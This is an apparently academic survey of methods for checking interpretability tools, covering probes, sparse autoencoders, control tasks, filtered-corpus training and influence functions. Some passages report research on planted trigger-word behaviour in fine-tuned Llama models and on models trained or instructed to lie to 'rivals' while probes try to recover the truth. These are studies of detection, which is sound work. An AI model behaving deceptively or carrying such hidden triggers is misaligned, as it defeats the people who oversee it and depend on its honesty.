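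Zhou and colleagues also tested text. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Researchers sometimes explain a network's output by its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of a text. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Nearly all the rationale models, which select some words and then classify the review from those alone, selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only half of each review had informative articles, some also selected the uninformative ones.

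*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, pairs small datasets with networks whose weights the researchers set by hand, and adds trained networks for comparison. Each pair isolates one behaviour, such as one input cancelling another. The benchmark exposed a mistake in a popular software library, which applied a correction in the wrong place in its version of DeepLIFT, an attribution method. Moving the correction to the right place reduced the method's error on that test to zero. Lee and colleagues accept that performance on handmade networks may not represent performance in real use.

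### Features computed from labels

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used GPT-2 Small, an ordinary language model with nothing planted in it. They chose a task that researchers had already studied closely. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first.

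Because the researchers wrote the prompts, they knew these attributes and could compute a reference feature for each value. The feature for "Mary" as the single name is the average activation over all prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. The overall average plus one feature for each attribute approximates a prompt's activation. To change "Mary" to another name, they subtracted the feature for "Mary" and added the feature for the other name. They compared this edit with inserting activations from a prompt that contained the other name. The two methods led the model to the same prediction more than 80% of the time for every attribute and every part of the circuit they tested.

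SAEs trained on activations from the task needed more edits for a smaller effect, and those trained on general web text often needed 32 or more edits. The general SAEs controlled the model about as well as task SAEs whose output directions had stayed random, which suggests that the general SAEs had learned little useful for this task.

An SAE can miss a concept that a model uses when the concept is rare or when a slightly stronger one hides it. The second failure would matter for a twin pair. Makelov and colleagues found it in one attention head, where the single and repeated names affected the output about equally, but the SAEs found many features for the single names and few for the repeated ones. The reference features for the single names were slightly larger. When the researchers subtracted part of them from the activations and trained new SAEs, the new SAEs found more features for the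 repeated names.

Only the content of the prompts and the effect of each edit are certain in this experiment. The reference features are a demanding standard, but GPT-2 may not store the names in those units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a useful set of features might not match attributes chosen by people. They also relied on a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand to choose where to look, and Gupta and colleagues later found that some components outside that circuit affect the output more than some inside it. The results concern an ordinary model, but only one small model on one task, and the researchers had not tuned the SAEs exhaustively. Developers now compare newer SAE designs on broader benchmark suites such as SAEBench and SynthSAEBench.

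### Certainty and realism

In Zhou and colleagues' image test, the right answer becomes less certain as the data become more natural. Suppose each picture keeps its original label with probability r, where r is at least 0.5, and a classifier is nearly perfect. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages how much accuracy the cue adds when it comes before the original picture and when it comes after. The cue raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 when it comes first and adds at least 1 − r when it comes second, because the picture alone allows an accuracy of at most r. The average is at least (1.5 − r)/2 and the total gain is 0.5, so the cue's correct share is at least 1.5 − r. This share must be 1 when the labels are random (r = 0.5), but it can be anything from 0.5 to 1 when all the original labels are kept (r = 1), so the test can no longer reject most answers.

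Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. They fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama model to respond with a fixed token whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. One version responded to the trigger more reliably but lost more of its other abilities. On that version, a form of occlusion applied to the prompt attributed the output entirely to the trigger, scoring 1.00, but it scored only 0.08 on the other version. The low score may be partly correct, because the second version responds to the trigger less reliably. The five methods they tested ranked in the same order on both versions, so the ranking was more consistent than the scores.

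Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy, artificial test will probably fail harder ones too, and Gupta and colleagues and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say much the same of their own benchmarks. This is plausible when the artificial model is simply easier, but an artificial model can also be unusual in a way that hurts a particular method. When one input cancelled another, gradient-based methods made larger errors on Lee and colleagues' handmade networks than on trained ones (0.175 versus 0.061 for DeepLIFT). The cancellation drives the gradient to zero in the handmade networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the computation over several neurons, so some gradient remains.

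A twin pair is more realistic than most of these tests, because both models learn from real text in the usual way, but it gives less certainty about the right answer. Nobody knows how the full model stores falconry, so a pair can't be used to check whether an SAE has found the right direction, which SynthSAEBench makes possible. A pair can show whether a method's output depends on the model having been trained on text about falconry. Compiled circuits and generated activations can't be used for this because they aren't learned from text.

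## Probes on models retrained with the concept's data removed or held constant

Two groups have come close to building twin models for testing probes. One retrained networks on data in which a grammatical property never varied, and the other retrained them without the images that seemed to matter most for a concept. In both cases, probes on the retrained networks did about as well as probes on the originals. The networks may learn the concept in some other way, or the probes may rely little on what the networks have learned.

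### Control tasks and selectivity

Probes learn from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to gauge this. Their main example is a probe that assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the matching control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. If "dog" draws the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb wherever it occurs. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, and the probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag. Most words recur in the test sentences, so memorising pays off there too, which it would not if the labels were shuffled separately for each example. The measure is

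selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task, but memorisation could account for much more of its accuracy. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its real-task accuracy only to 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

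Selectivity also distinguished ELMo's second layer from an untrained network more clearly than accuracy did. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's trained word embeddings into an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on that network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the identity of a word is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there must rely more on what ELMo has learned about words in context.

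These figures also show a weakness of selectivity, which is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same kind of linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with the untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although other tests had ranked it best. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, where the best possible model only memorises. A selectivity of 26.0 therefore does not mean that ELMo supplied 26 points of the accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with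 Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the subtraction with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which penalises complicated probes.

### Memorising probes in recent work

Researchers still use selectivity. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe with low selectivity may have used either the property or a spurious feature. Some newer controls test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin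 of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. A researcher could similarly test a falconry probe by shuffling the labels among passages that name the same birds.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how common memorising can be. Nadaf trained 1,272 probes, each with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, on six language models to predict the answers to simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. Of the 591 probes that fitted their training data almost perfectly, 426 had the right answer among their ten best guesses for less than 10% of the test inputs, none of which were in the training data.

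Those failures were visible without a control task because the test inputs were new. The control task revealed a different problem when probes had to name an object's colour. The right answer was among their ten best guesses 82–88% of the time on every model, but probes trained on shuffled answers scored even higher, at 88–99%. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can score well by ranking the colours first, whatever the object. Nadaf concludes that no decoder in the study could recover the colour of a particular object. But with so few colours, a top-ten score can hardly show this, because it would be much the same if the activations did contain the answer.

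Two other papers offer ways to rule out memorising by the probe. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) limits how much memorising can raise training accuracy. If a probe can store P bits and is trained on N balanced examples whose labels are unpredictable from the activations, its training accuracy can exceed 50% only by a margin proportional to √(P/N), so a hundred times as many examples cut the margin to a tenth. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) compresses the activations into fewer dimensions, so the probe has fewer parameters, and checks whether its accuracy drops. Neither method rules out a probe that uses a real regularity in the input, such as the word "hawk" in passages about falconry.

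### Training with a grammatical property held constant

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the network's training data but not the probe's labels. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had decoded properties such as tense from such networks, and had often taken this as a sign that the networks rely on them.

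Ravichander and colleagues took their training data from MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. They selected the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this subset, so it cannot help a network choose the right answer. They made similar subsets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same architectures on ordinary MultiNLI samples of equal size.

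They then froze each network and trained a probe on a separate set of sentences in which the property did vary, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe's training and test sentences shared none of the words that reveal the answer, such as the main verbs, so the probe could not succeed by memorising which verbs are in the past tense.

The table gives probe accuracies for one architecture, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states (a BiLSTM).

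| Property probed | Pretrained embeddings, ordinary sample | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random starting embeddings, ordinary sample | Random starting embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% | 63.75% | 63.07% |
| Subject number | 79.53% | 78.81% | 68.50% | 69.12% |
| Object number | 76.11% | 75.48% | 63.89% | 63.77% |

With pretrained embeddings, holding tense constant lowered the probe's score by 0.14 points. The largest drop across all four architectures and three properties was 2.6 points. Probes scored lower on the networks trained with the property held constant in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the average drop across all 12 was 0.8 points, so varying the property in training may raise probe scores a little. Ravichander and colleagues give one figure for each network and don't report how much it changes between training runs.

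Most of the information about tense came from the embeddings. The networks started with GloVe word vectors, which were pretrained on a large body of general text where tense varies freely. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging BiLSTM on the full MultiNLI data with random starting vectors instead of GloVe, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.4%, a loss of about two thirds of its margin over guessing. The probes for subject and object number lost about nine points each. The networks in the first comparison were therefore poor ablated models, because their GloVe vectors already contained information about the target concept.

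The networks with random starting embeddings are closer to a twin pair, because everything in them was trained on the selected sentences. Their probes scored far lower but stayed above 50%, and holding the property constant again made little difference. The probe on the constant-property network scored lower in seven of the 12 comparisons and higher in five.

Even these networks saw some variation in the property. The selection applied only to the main clause, so a sentence with a past-tense main verb could still have a present-tense verb elsewhere, and a sentence with a singular subject could contain plural nouns. Some sentences that should have been excluded probably got in too, because the automatic rules for labelling sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only about 88–89% of the time.

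### A letter that carries no information

Ravichander and colleagues also used artificial strings so that they could control the data completely. They trained a network to determine whether two strings, made up mostly of the letters "a" and "b", began with the same letter. In one version of the data, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe on the trained network detected whether a string contained one with accuracy well above chance.

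They call this incidental encoding, meaning that a network's activations retain a property its task doesn't require. Smaller networks retained less of the property. When the researchers varied the hidden state from 10 to 600 units, the network's accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, but the probe did worse on the smaller versions. Giving the probe more units did not consistently improve its score.

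The experiment tests a property that is present in the training data but useless for the task, whereas an ablated model's training data should not contain the target knowledge at all. A network trained only on "a" and "b" and then probed on strings that also contain "c" would be closer to an ablated model.

### Removing the most influential images

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, removed examples of the concept itself. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 labelled photographs. They then probed the classifiers for snakes, which make up 17 of the ImageNet classes, and for high-to-low-frequency transitions, where fine detail meets a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background.

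The experiment had four steps:

1. Train 20 networks from different random starting points, and fit a linear probe for the concept to one layer of each.
2. Use TRAK, a training-data attribution method, to score every training image by its effect on the probes' predictions, averaged over a set of validation images.
3. Remove the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images with the highest scores and retrain the networks.
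4. Fit new probes and compare their accuracy with that of the old ones.

Even removing 10,000 images did not change accuracy for either concept. Konz and colleagues conclude that networks learn a concept from many examples rather than a few special ones. They point out that most examples had similar attribution scores, so removing some of them should have little effect.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many snake images remained in the networks' training data. The probe's training set included all of them, and half of its 4,374 images showed snakes, so there were 2,187 to begin with. Even if every removed image showed a snake, at least 2,087 remained after the first cut, of 100 images, and at least 1,187 after the second, of 1,000. The removal of 10,000 images could have left anywhere from none to nearly all of them, and Konz and colleagues do not report the number. Some of the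 highest-scoring images only had textures resembling snakeskin, so the removed images were not all of snakes. Without the count, the experiment can't show what happens to a snake probe when a network is trained without any snake images.

The other limitations support the same conclusion. Konz and colleagues report no comparison with removing images at random. If TRAK's scores were inaccurate, the experiment would show only that a concept survives the loss of up to 8% of the data. The validation set for frequency transitions had only 20 images, so each image counted for five percentage points and smaller changes in a single network would not be detected. Frequency transitions are also hard to remove from the data because they are everywhere in photographs.

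### Why the probes still succeed

The probes could have learned the properties from their own labels, with little help from the networks. The tense results count against this, because the same kind of probe with the same labels lost 21 points when the network started from random embeddings. The activations must therefore have supplied much of the accuracy. The question is more open for snakes. The new probes trained on the same 2,187 snake photographs as before, including any that the retrained networks had not seen. Probes on the earliest layers did badly, so the labels were not enough on their own. But a network that has learned about scales from lizards might give a probe enough information to learn to recognize snakes from those labels.

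The decodable information more likely comes from the input. The simplest of Ravichander and colleagues' architectures adds up the word vectors of a sentence. With GloVe vectors and tense held constant, it scored 82.2%, within a point of the BiLSTM, so nearly all the decodable information about tense was available without processing word order. With random starting vectors, the probe could still use other words in the sentence. An auxiliary such as "are" indicates a plural subject even if the noun wasn't in the probe's training data, which may be why subject number had the highest scores.

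Incidental encoding is compatible with this explanation, since a network can only retain what its input contains, but it is unclear whether training contributed anything. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compared untrained image networks with networks trained to classify one feature, such as shape, while other features, such as texture, varied independently of the label. Probes could decode the irrelevant features from the untrained network. Training made these features less decodable, though they stayed above chance. A probe that finds an irrelevant property may therefore be detecting information that was decodable before training and that training only partly removed. Ravichander and colleagues did not include an untrained network in their comparisons, so the 63% for tense could have the same origin.

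In a twin pair, as in the falconry example, only the difference between the two models' probe scores reflects the removed texts. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiments, the corresponding difference was close to zero.

### Probes that fit two targets equally well

A probe can pass every test on new examples and still track the wrong property if that property matches the intended one throughout the data. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model's answer is correct. Models usually judge their correct answers to be right and their wrong answers to be wrong, so such a probe might instead be detecting the model's own judgement.

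Lu asked four language models to answer questions about mathematics and films, and then to judge whether their answers were right. Lu computed a "truth" direction on one subject in a standard way, by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, and applied it to the other subject. The informative cases are wrong answers that the model judged right and correct answers that it judged wrong. Among these, the direction tended to rank the wrong answers above the correct ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

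A little algebra explains how this can happen. Let t be the average change in the activations when an answer is correct rather than wrong, and s the change when the model endorses it rather than rejects it. If a researcher compares only correct, endorsed answers with wrong, rejected ones, the resulting direction is s + t. Going from a rejected correct answer to an endorsed wrong one changes the activations by s − t. The score therefore changes by

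(s − t) · (s + t) = ‖s‖² − ‖t‖²

This is positive when self-judgement has the larger effect on the activations. Lu kept only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and prompts it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one, and testing it on more conversations with allies can't show which. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

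In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to lie to rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the true bit, the probe may have been reading a retained copy of it.

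A second experiment raises a more serious problem for twin pairs. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording and a probe trained on another both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the first probe scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. The model's weights were identical throughout, so the difference came entirely from the direction each probe had learned.

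Researchers who compare twins generally have to train a new probe for each model. As Konz and colleagues note, separately trained networks may arrange their activations differently, so a direction found in one may be meaningless in the other. A gap between the full and ablated models could then arise because one probe detects falconry and the other detects birds of prey, even if both score well on the validation passages. The test passages need to include cases where only one of these topics appears, such as descriptions of wild hawks and accounts of falconry law that name no birds.

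## Language models trained without a grammatical construction or a fact

An ablated model that learns the target knowledge from indirect evidence is a poor negative case for testing an interpretability method. Several groups have removed a grammatical construction or a fact from the training data and measured what the models still learned. Models often learn a missing grammatical rule from related sentences. An arbitrary fact is easier to keep out of a model, but only if researchers remove far more than the sentences that state it.

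### Filtered corpus training

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, applied 15 grammatical filters, one at a time. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take about three million sentences from English Wikipedia and label their grammar with an automatic parser.
2. Delete every sentence that contains the target construction. The filters are deliberately broad, so they delete some harmless sentences too.
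3. Cut the full corpus and every filtered corpus to 2.4 million lines.
4. Train new models from scratch on each corpus. Patil and colleagues trained five transformers and five LSTMs (an older, recurrent design) per corpus, 160 models in all.
5. Test the models on pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

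For an architecture M, a filter F and a test B, the accuracy delta is

Δ(M, F, B) = accuracy of M on B after training on the filtered corpus − accuracy of M on B after training on the full corpus

One filter removes sentences whose subject is modified by a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the verb has to agree with "sketch" although "lights" is closer. It deleted 18.5% of the sentences. The remaining text still had simpler subjects that agreed with their verbs, and it had phrases like "a sketch of lights" in other positions, such as after the verb. A model could combine the two to handle the deleted construction. The transformers' accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 74.2%, so they kept most of the ability. The LSTMs' accuracy fell from 81.3% to 58.1%, not far above guessing. The filter therefore produced a good negative case only with the LSTMs.

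Across all the tests that matched a model's filter, the average delta was −4.6 for transformers and −5.4 for LSTMs. Patil and colleagues conclude that both can generalise from indirect evidence. But some losses were large. One involved negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that normally need a context such as a negation or "only". English allows "Only Bill would ever complain" but not "Even Bill would ever complain". Deleting the sentences in which such a word follows "only" removed 0.09% of the corpus, yet accuracy on these pairs fell from 92% to 63% for the transformers and by 7 points for the LSTMs.

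A small delta can also mean that the full model already did poorly on the construction. On pairs such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen", the full transformers scored 39% and the full LSTMs 31%. Both scores are worse than guessing, so a twin pair built on this construction could not test any interpretability method.

Filtering can also weaken a model's preference without changing its accuracy. Both architectures always preferred "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" to the version with "herself", with or without the filter. But filtering reduced the average gap in log probability from 8.3 to between 4.5 and 4.9. A method sensitive to the strength of a preference could correctly distinguish the filtered models from the unfiltered ones despite their identical accuracy.

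Patil and colleagues did not probe their models, but they point to a study by Jumelet and colleagues (2021) that suggests how such generalisation works. Negative polarity items such as "ever" tend to occur where a general statement implies a more specific one, as "no bird flew" implies "no hawk flew". Probes could detect this property of a context in LSTMs, and it correlated closely with the models' predictions about where "ever" can go. A model that learns the property from some contexts can apply it to a context that the filter removed.

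### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, traced indirect evidence to its sources. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their corpus of about 100 million words contained 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They deleted these, added other text to keep the corpus the same size, and trained small transformers from scratch.

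To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four corrupted versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, and one each without the article, the adjective and the number. The score for a phrase C is

(1/|C|) · log [p_m(C | preceding text) / p_u(C)]

where p_m is the model's probability, p_u is the probability based on word frequencies alone, and |C| is the phrase's length. Dividing by p_u keeps a phrase from winning just because its words are common.

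Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models trained without the deleted phrases passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips, but a model that ranked the five versions at random would pass 20% of the time. With either baseline, the ablated models kept more than half of the full models' margin over chance. They also matched some finer human preferences, such as the one against "a blue five pencils".

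Leakage probably doesn't explain this. The search had found 17 of the 18 phrases in a hand-checked sample. Misra and Mahowald also simulated a leak by putting 300 scrambled phrases into the training data, and the models' scores barely changed. In another version of the corpus, they rewrote all the phrases in an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version passed 37% of the tests for that order and about 43% of the tests for the real construction, which had been removed from their training data.

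To find what carried the learning, they removed further constructions along with the target and measured how far the scores of the correct phrases fell. Two kinds of text mattered most:

- Phrases that treat a measured quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way". The corpus had about 63,000 of these.
- The general tendency for "a" or "an" to precede an adjective, which happens about 15 times as often as it precedes a number. Misra and Mahowald removed text until the two were equally common.

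Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look the most similar. Random deletions as large as the biggest targeted one did less damage than removing either of the two important kinds. The tendency of "a" to precede adjectives is a fact about word order, so part of the 47% may reflect a fairly shallow preference. But models based on the frequencies of two- and four-word sequences passed none of the items, so those frequencies can't be the whole explanation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study grammatical generalisation.

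### Invented words

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, had much less success with indirect evidence. They added sentences containing invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia text and trained a small language model from scratch. If the invented word is "wug", one test is whether the model prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The added sentences gave three kinds of evidence:

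- direct, the correct test sentence itself;
- lexically indirect, the same structure with other words, such as "wug is painting herself";
- syntactically indirect, a different structure, such as "wug judges her work".

The models saw each added sentence up to 100 times. Direct evidence generally raised accuracy across the seven grammatical phenomena. Lexically indirect evidence helped in four of them, though more slowly. Syntactically indirect evidence rarely helped, and in one case, training on sentences like "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" made models worse at recognising that "wug" takes an object. Oba and colleagues suspect that the models had learned only that nothing follows the word.

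These results look like the opposite of the previous two because the models had to learn something different. In a filtered corpus, only the combination of words is new, and a model can still learn from thousands of other sentences that "sketch" is singular. An invented word does not appear in the ordinary text, and Oba and colleagues had also left off the plural "s" so that the word's form would give no clues. When they restored the "s", accuracy without any added sentences rose from 47.0% to 80.5% for agreement with "this" and "these", and from 62.2% to 83.3% for agreement between subject and verb. With pronounceable invented words made of ordinary word pieces, accuracy was between 81% and 91% on all three phenomena they tried. The models had evidently learned the agreement rules from the ordinary text and lacked only information about the new word.

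A hundred repetitions of a sentence are also far less evidence than the 63,000 related phrases in Misra and Mahowald's corpus, which was about six times as large as Oba and colleagues'. Oba and colleagues did not vary the size of their corpus, so their experiment can't separate the effect of corpus size from that of using invented words.

### Controlling the data exactly

Deleting sentences to remove a construction or fact also changes other properties of the corpus. Patil and colleagues gave every corpus the same number of lines, but the one without prepositional phrases in subjects had 4.2% fewer tokens because the filter tended to remove long sentences. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete et al., 2026) avoids such side effects by generating the training data from artificial languages.

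Each language comes from a probabilistic finite automaton, a set of states joined by transitions, where each transition emits a symbol and has a probability. One automaton produces either strings made only of "a" or strings with an odd number of "b"s. Making the odd-"b" branch more probable gives the model more examples of it but also changes the typical length of the strings. If a model does badly on that branch, the cause could be too few examples, the string lengths, or the difficulty of the task.

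Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore fix the number of times an event occurs in the corpus and leave the automaton unchanged. They replace each transition's probability with a list, in which entry k holds the probability of having passed through the target event k times. A target transition moves the probability one place along the list, and any other transition leaves it in place. Adding up the lists over all paths gives the probability of each count, from which a program can sample a corpus with exactly N events. They can then compare two averages of a model's error M:

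E[M | count = N] and E[M | do(count = N)]

The correlational analysis uses corpora that happen to contain N events, so it over-represents automata that naturally produce about N of them. The interventional analysis sets the count directly and keeps the original mix of automata. Their results differed in all three experiments, and in one the correlational trend ran in the opposite direction.

This supports the twin design, in which developers remove text deliberately rather than comparing models whose data happen to differ. It also shows why filtered corpora need controls such as random deletion, since filtering real text can't hold everything else constant. Even with exact control over the data, a full model can fail to learn a concept that its data contain in abundance. On strings with an odd number of "b"s, the transformer's error levelled off as examples were added, while the LSTM's fell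 to about a tenth of the transformer's.

### Facts about named people and places

Facts should be easier to remove than grammar, because the rest of the language doesn't imply, for example, that Einstein died in Princeton. But it is hard to find all the text that states or implies a given fact. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this text they had to delete. They removed evidence for 500 facts from Persian text in several ways, then continued training an English model of 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of that text. The models then had to pick the right answer in Persian from five similar ones.

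| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, all evidence kept | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both subject and answer removed | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% |

Deleting every sentence that names both a fact's subject and its answer, such as Einstein and Princeton, removed only about a third of what the Persian text had contributed. Oji and colleagues suggest that the models still connected subjects and answers that appear in neighbouring sentences. Deleting every mention of the subject removed about two thirds, and the random deletions show that the loss of text was not the cause.

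The last third probably came from English. After the stricter deletion, accuracy on facts that the model got wrong in English was 24.4%, almost the same as the 24.1% for the model with no Persian training. The models also did better on subjects that were common in the English text. They are not a twin pair, since their English training still included the facts. A developer who filters only one language of a multilingual corpus may therefore leave the model able to learn the fact from another language.

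Correct answers can also come from guessing. When Oji and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random instead of choosing similar ones, accuracy after the stricter deletion rose from 32.4% to 42.4%. A Persian name makes an Iranian city the likely birthplace, even if the model has learned nothing about the person.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained matched pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on text in which software had replaced names of people, places and other entities with numbered placeholders throughout the corpus. Each name keeps the same placeholder within a document, so the text still makes sense. For models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 2.5 billion tokens, replacing the names lowered accuracy without supporting text from 34.7% to 3.9% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, and from 33.4% to 1.8%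 on questions from SQuAD.

This is less conclusive than it looks because Cohen and colleagues anonymise the test questions too. A question about where Einstein died becomes one about where a nameless person died, which no model could answer from memory, however much it had learned about Einstein. The test also can't show whether leakage matters, even though the software missed 10–13% of the mentions and the text kept its dates, numbers, pronouns and descriptions that identify someone without a name.

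The experiment is better evidence about which abilities remain after names are removed. Given a passage containing the answer, the anonymised model scored 59.8% on SQuAD, compared with 55.9% for its twin. On a test of physical common sense, it scored 76.2%, compared with 70.5%. Removing names left the ability to read and reason about text intact, which a twin pair needs if a probe is to isolate the missing facts.

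Other groups offer tools for more selective experiments. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to edit batches of training data and retrain model checkpoints on them. If a checkpoint comes from partway through training, researchers have to make sure that earlier batches hadn't already taught the fact. *LMEnt* (2025) helps researchers find mentions of an entity by labeling the entities in English Wikipedia using links and coreference, so a search for Einstein can also find sentences that call him "he". In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) leave facts in the text but exclude their values from the training loss, so that the model learns to look them up in a database.

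### What deletion can keep out

It is easiest to keep a model from learning things it can't infer from the remaining text, such as where a particular person died or what an idiom means. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, found this pattern in models trained on at most 100 million words. Their best model barely separated figurative from literal uses of idioms, with an AUROC of 0.55 (guessing gives 0.5). But it gave the correct noun an average probability of 81% in phrases like "day upon day" that never occurred in its training data. Rozner and colleagues did not delete anything, and the model had probably seen other phrases of the same form. They infer that a model probably has to see expressions with fixed words to learn them, but can extend an abstract pattern to new words.

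Grammatical rules are much harder to keep out, because the text that teaches them is spread throughout the language. Also removing related constructions weakens the ablated model further, but each deletion removes more ordinary text and makes the two models less alike. Facts that a model can guess from a name or from general knowledge have the same problem.

Most subjects contain both facts that a model can infer from other text and facts that it can't. In falconry, a filter could plausibly keep a model from learning that jesses are the straps on a falcon's legs. It could hardly keep the model from inferring that a hungry hawk will return to someone who feeds it, since texts about birds and animal training imply this. Researchers who need clear negative cases should therefore choose facts like the first, and confirm that the ablated model does no better than guessing when the wrong answers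 are plausible. When the knowledge can be inferred, as with the construction in "a beautiful five days", even a perfect interpretability method should find some of the concept in the ablated model.

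## Influence functions tested against filtered corpora

The most direct test so far of an interpretability method on twin pairs concerns training-data attribution. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed grammatical constructions and facts from a corpus, trained full and ablated models, and checked whether influence functions could identify the removed sentences in the full model's training data. The results depended heavily on the target knowledge. For one construction, 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it, but for Wikipedia facts the best method reached only 26%.

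### From leave-one-out retraining to a formula

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining, measured as a change in the model's loss on a query. A language model's loss on a sentence is low when it gives the sentence a high probability. The derivation has five steps:

1. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples, (1/n) Σ L(θ, z_i).
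2. Give one example z some extra weight ε, so that training minimises (1/n) Σ L(θ, z_i) + ε L(θ, z). Setting ε to −1/n removes the example.
3. At a minimum, the gradient is zero. As ε changes, the weights have to move so that it stays zero, which requires H · dθ/dε = −∇L(θ*, z). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
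4. Solving for the movement gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z). The weights move furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat.
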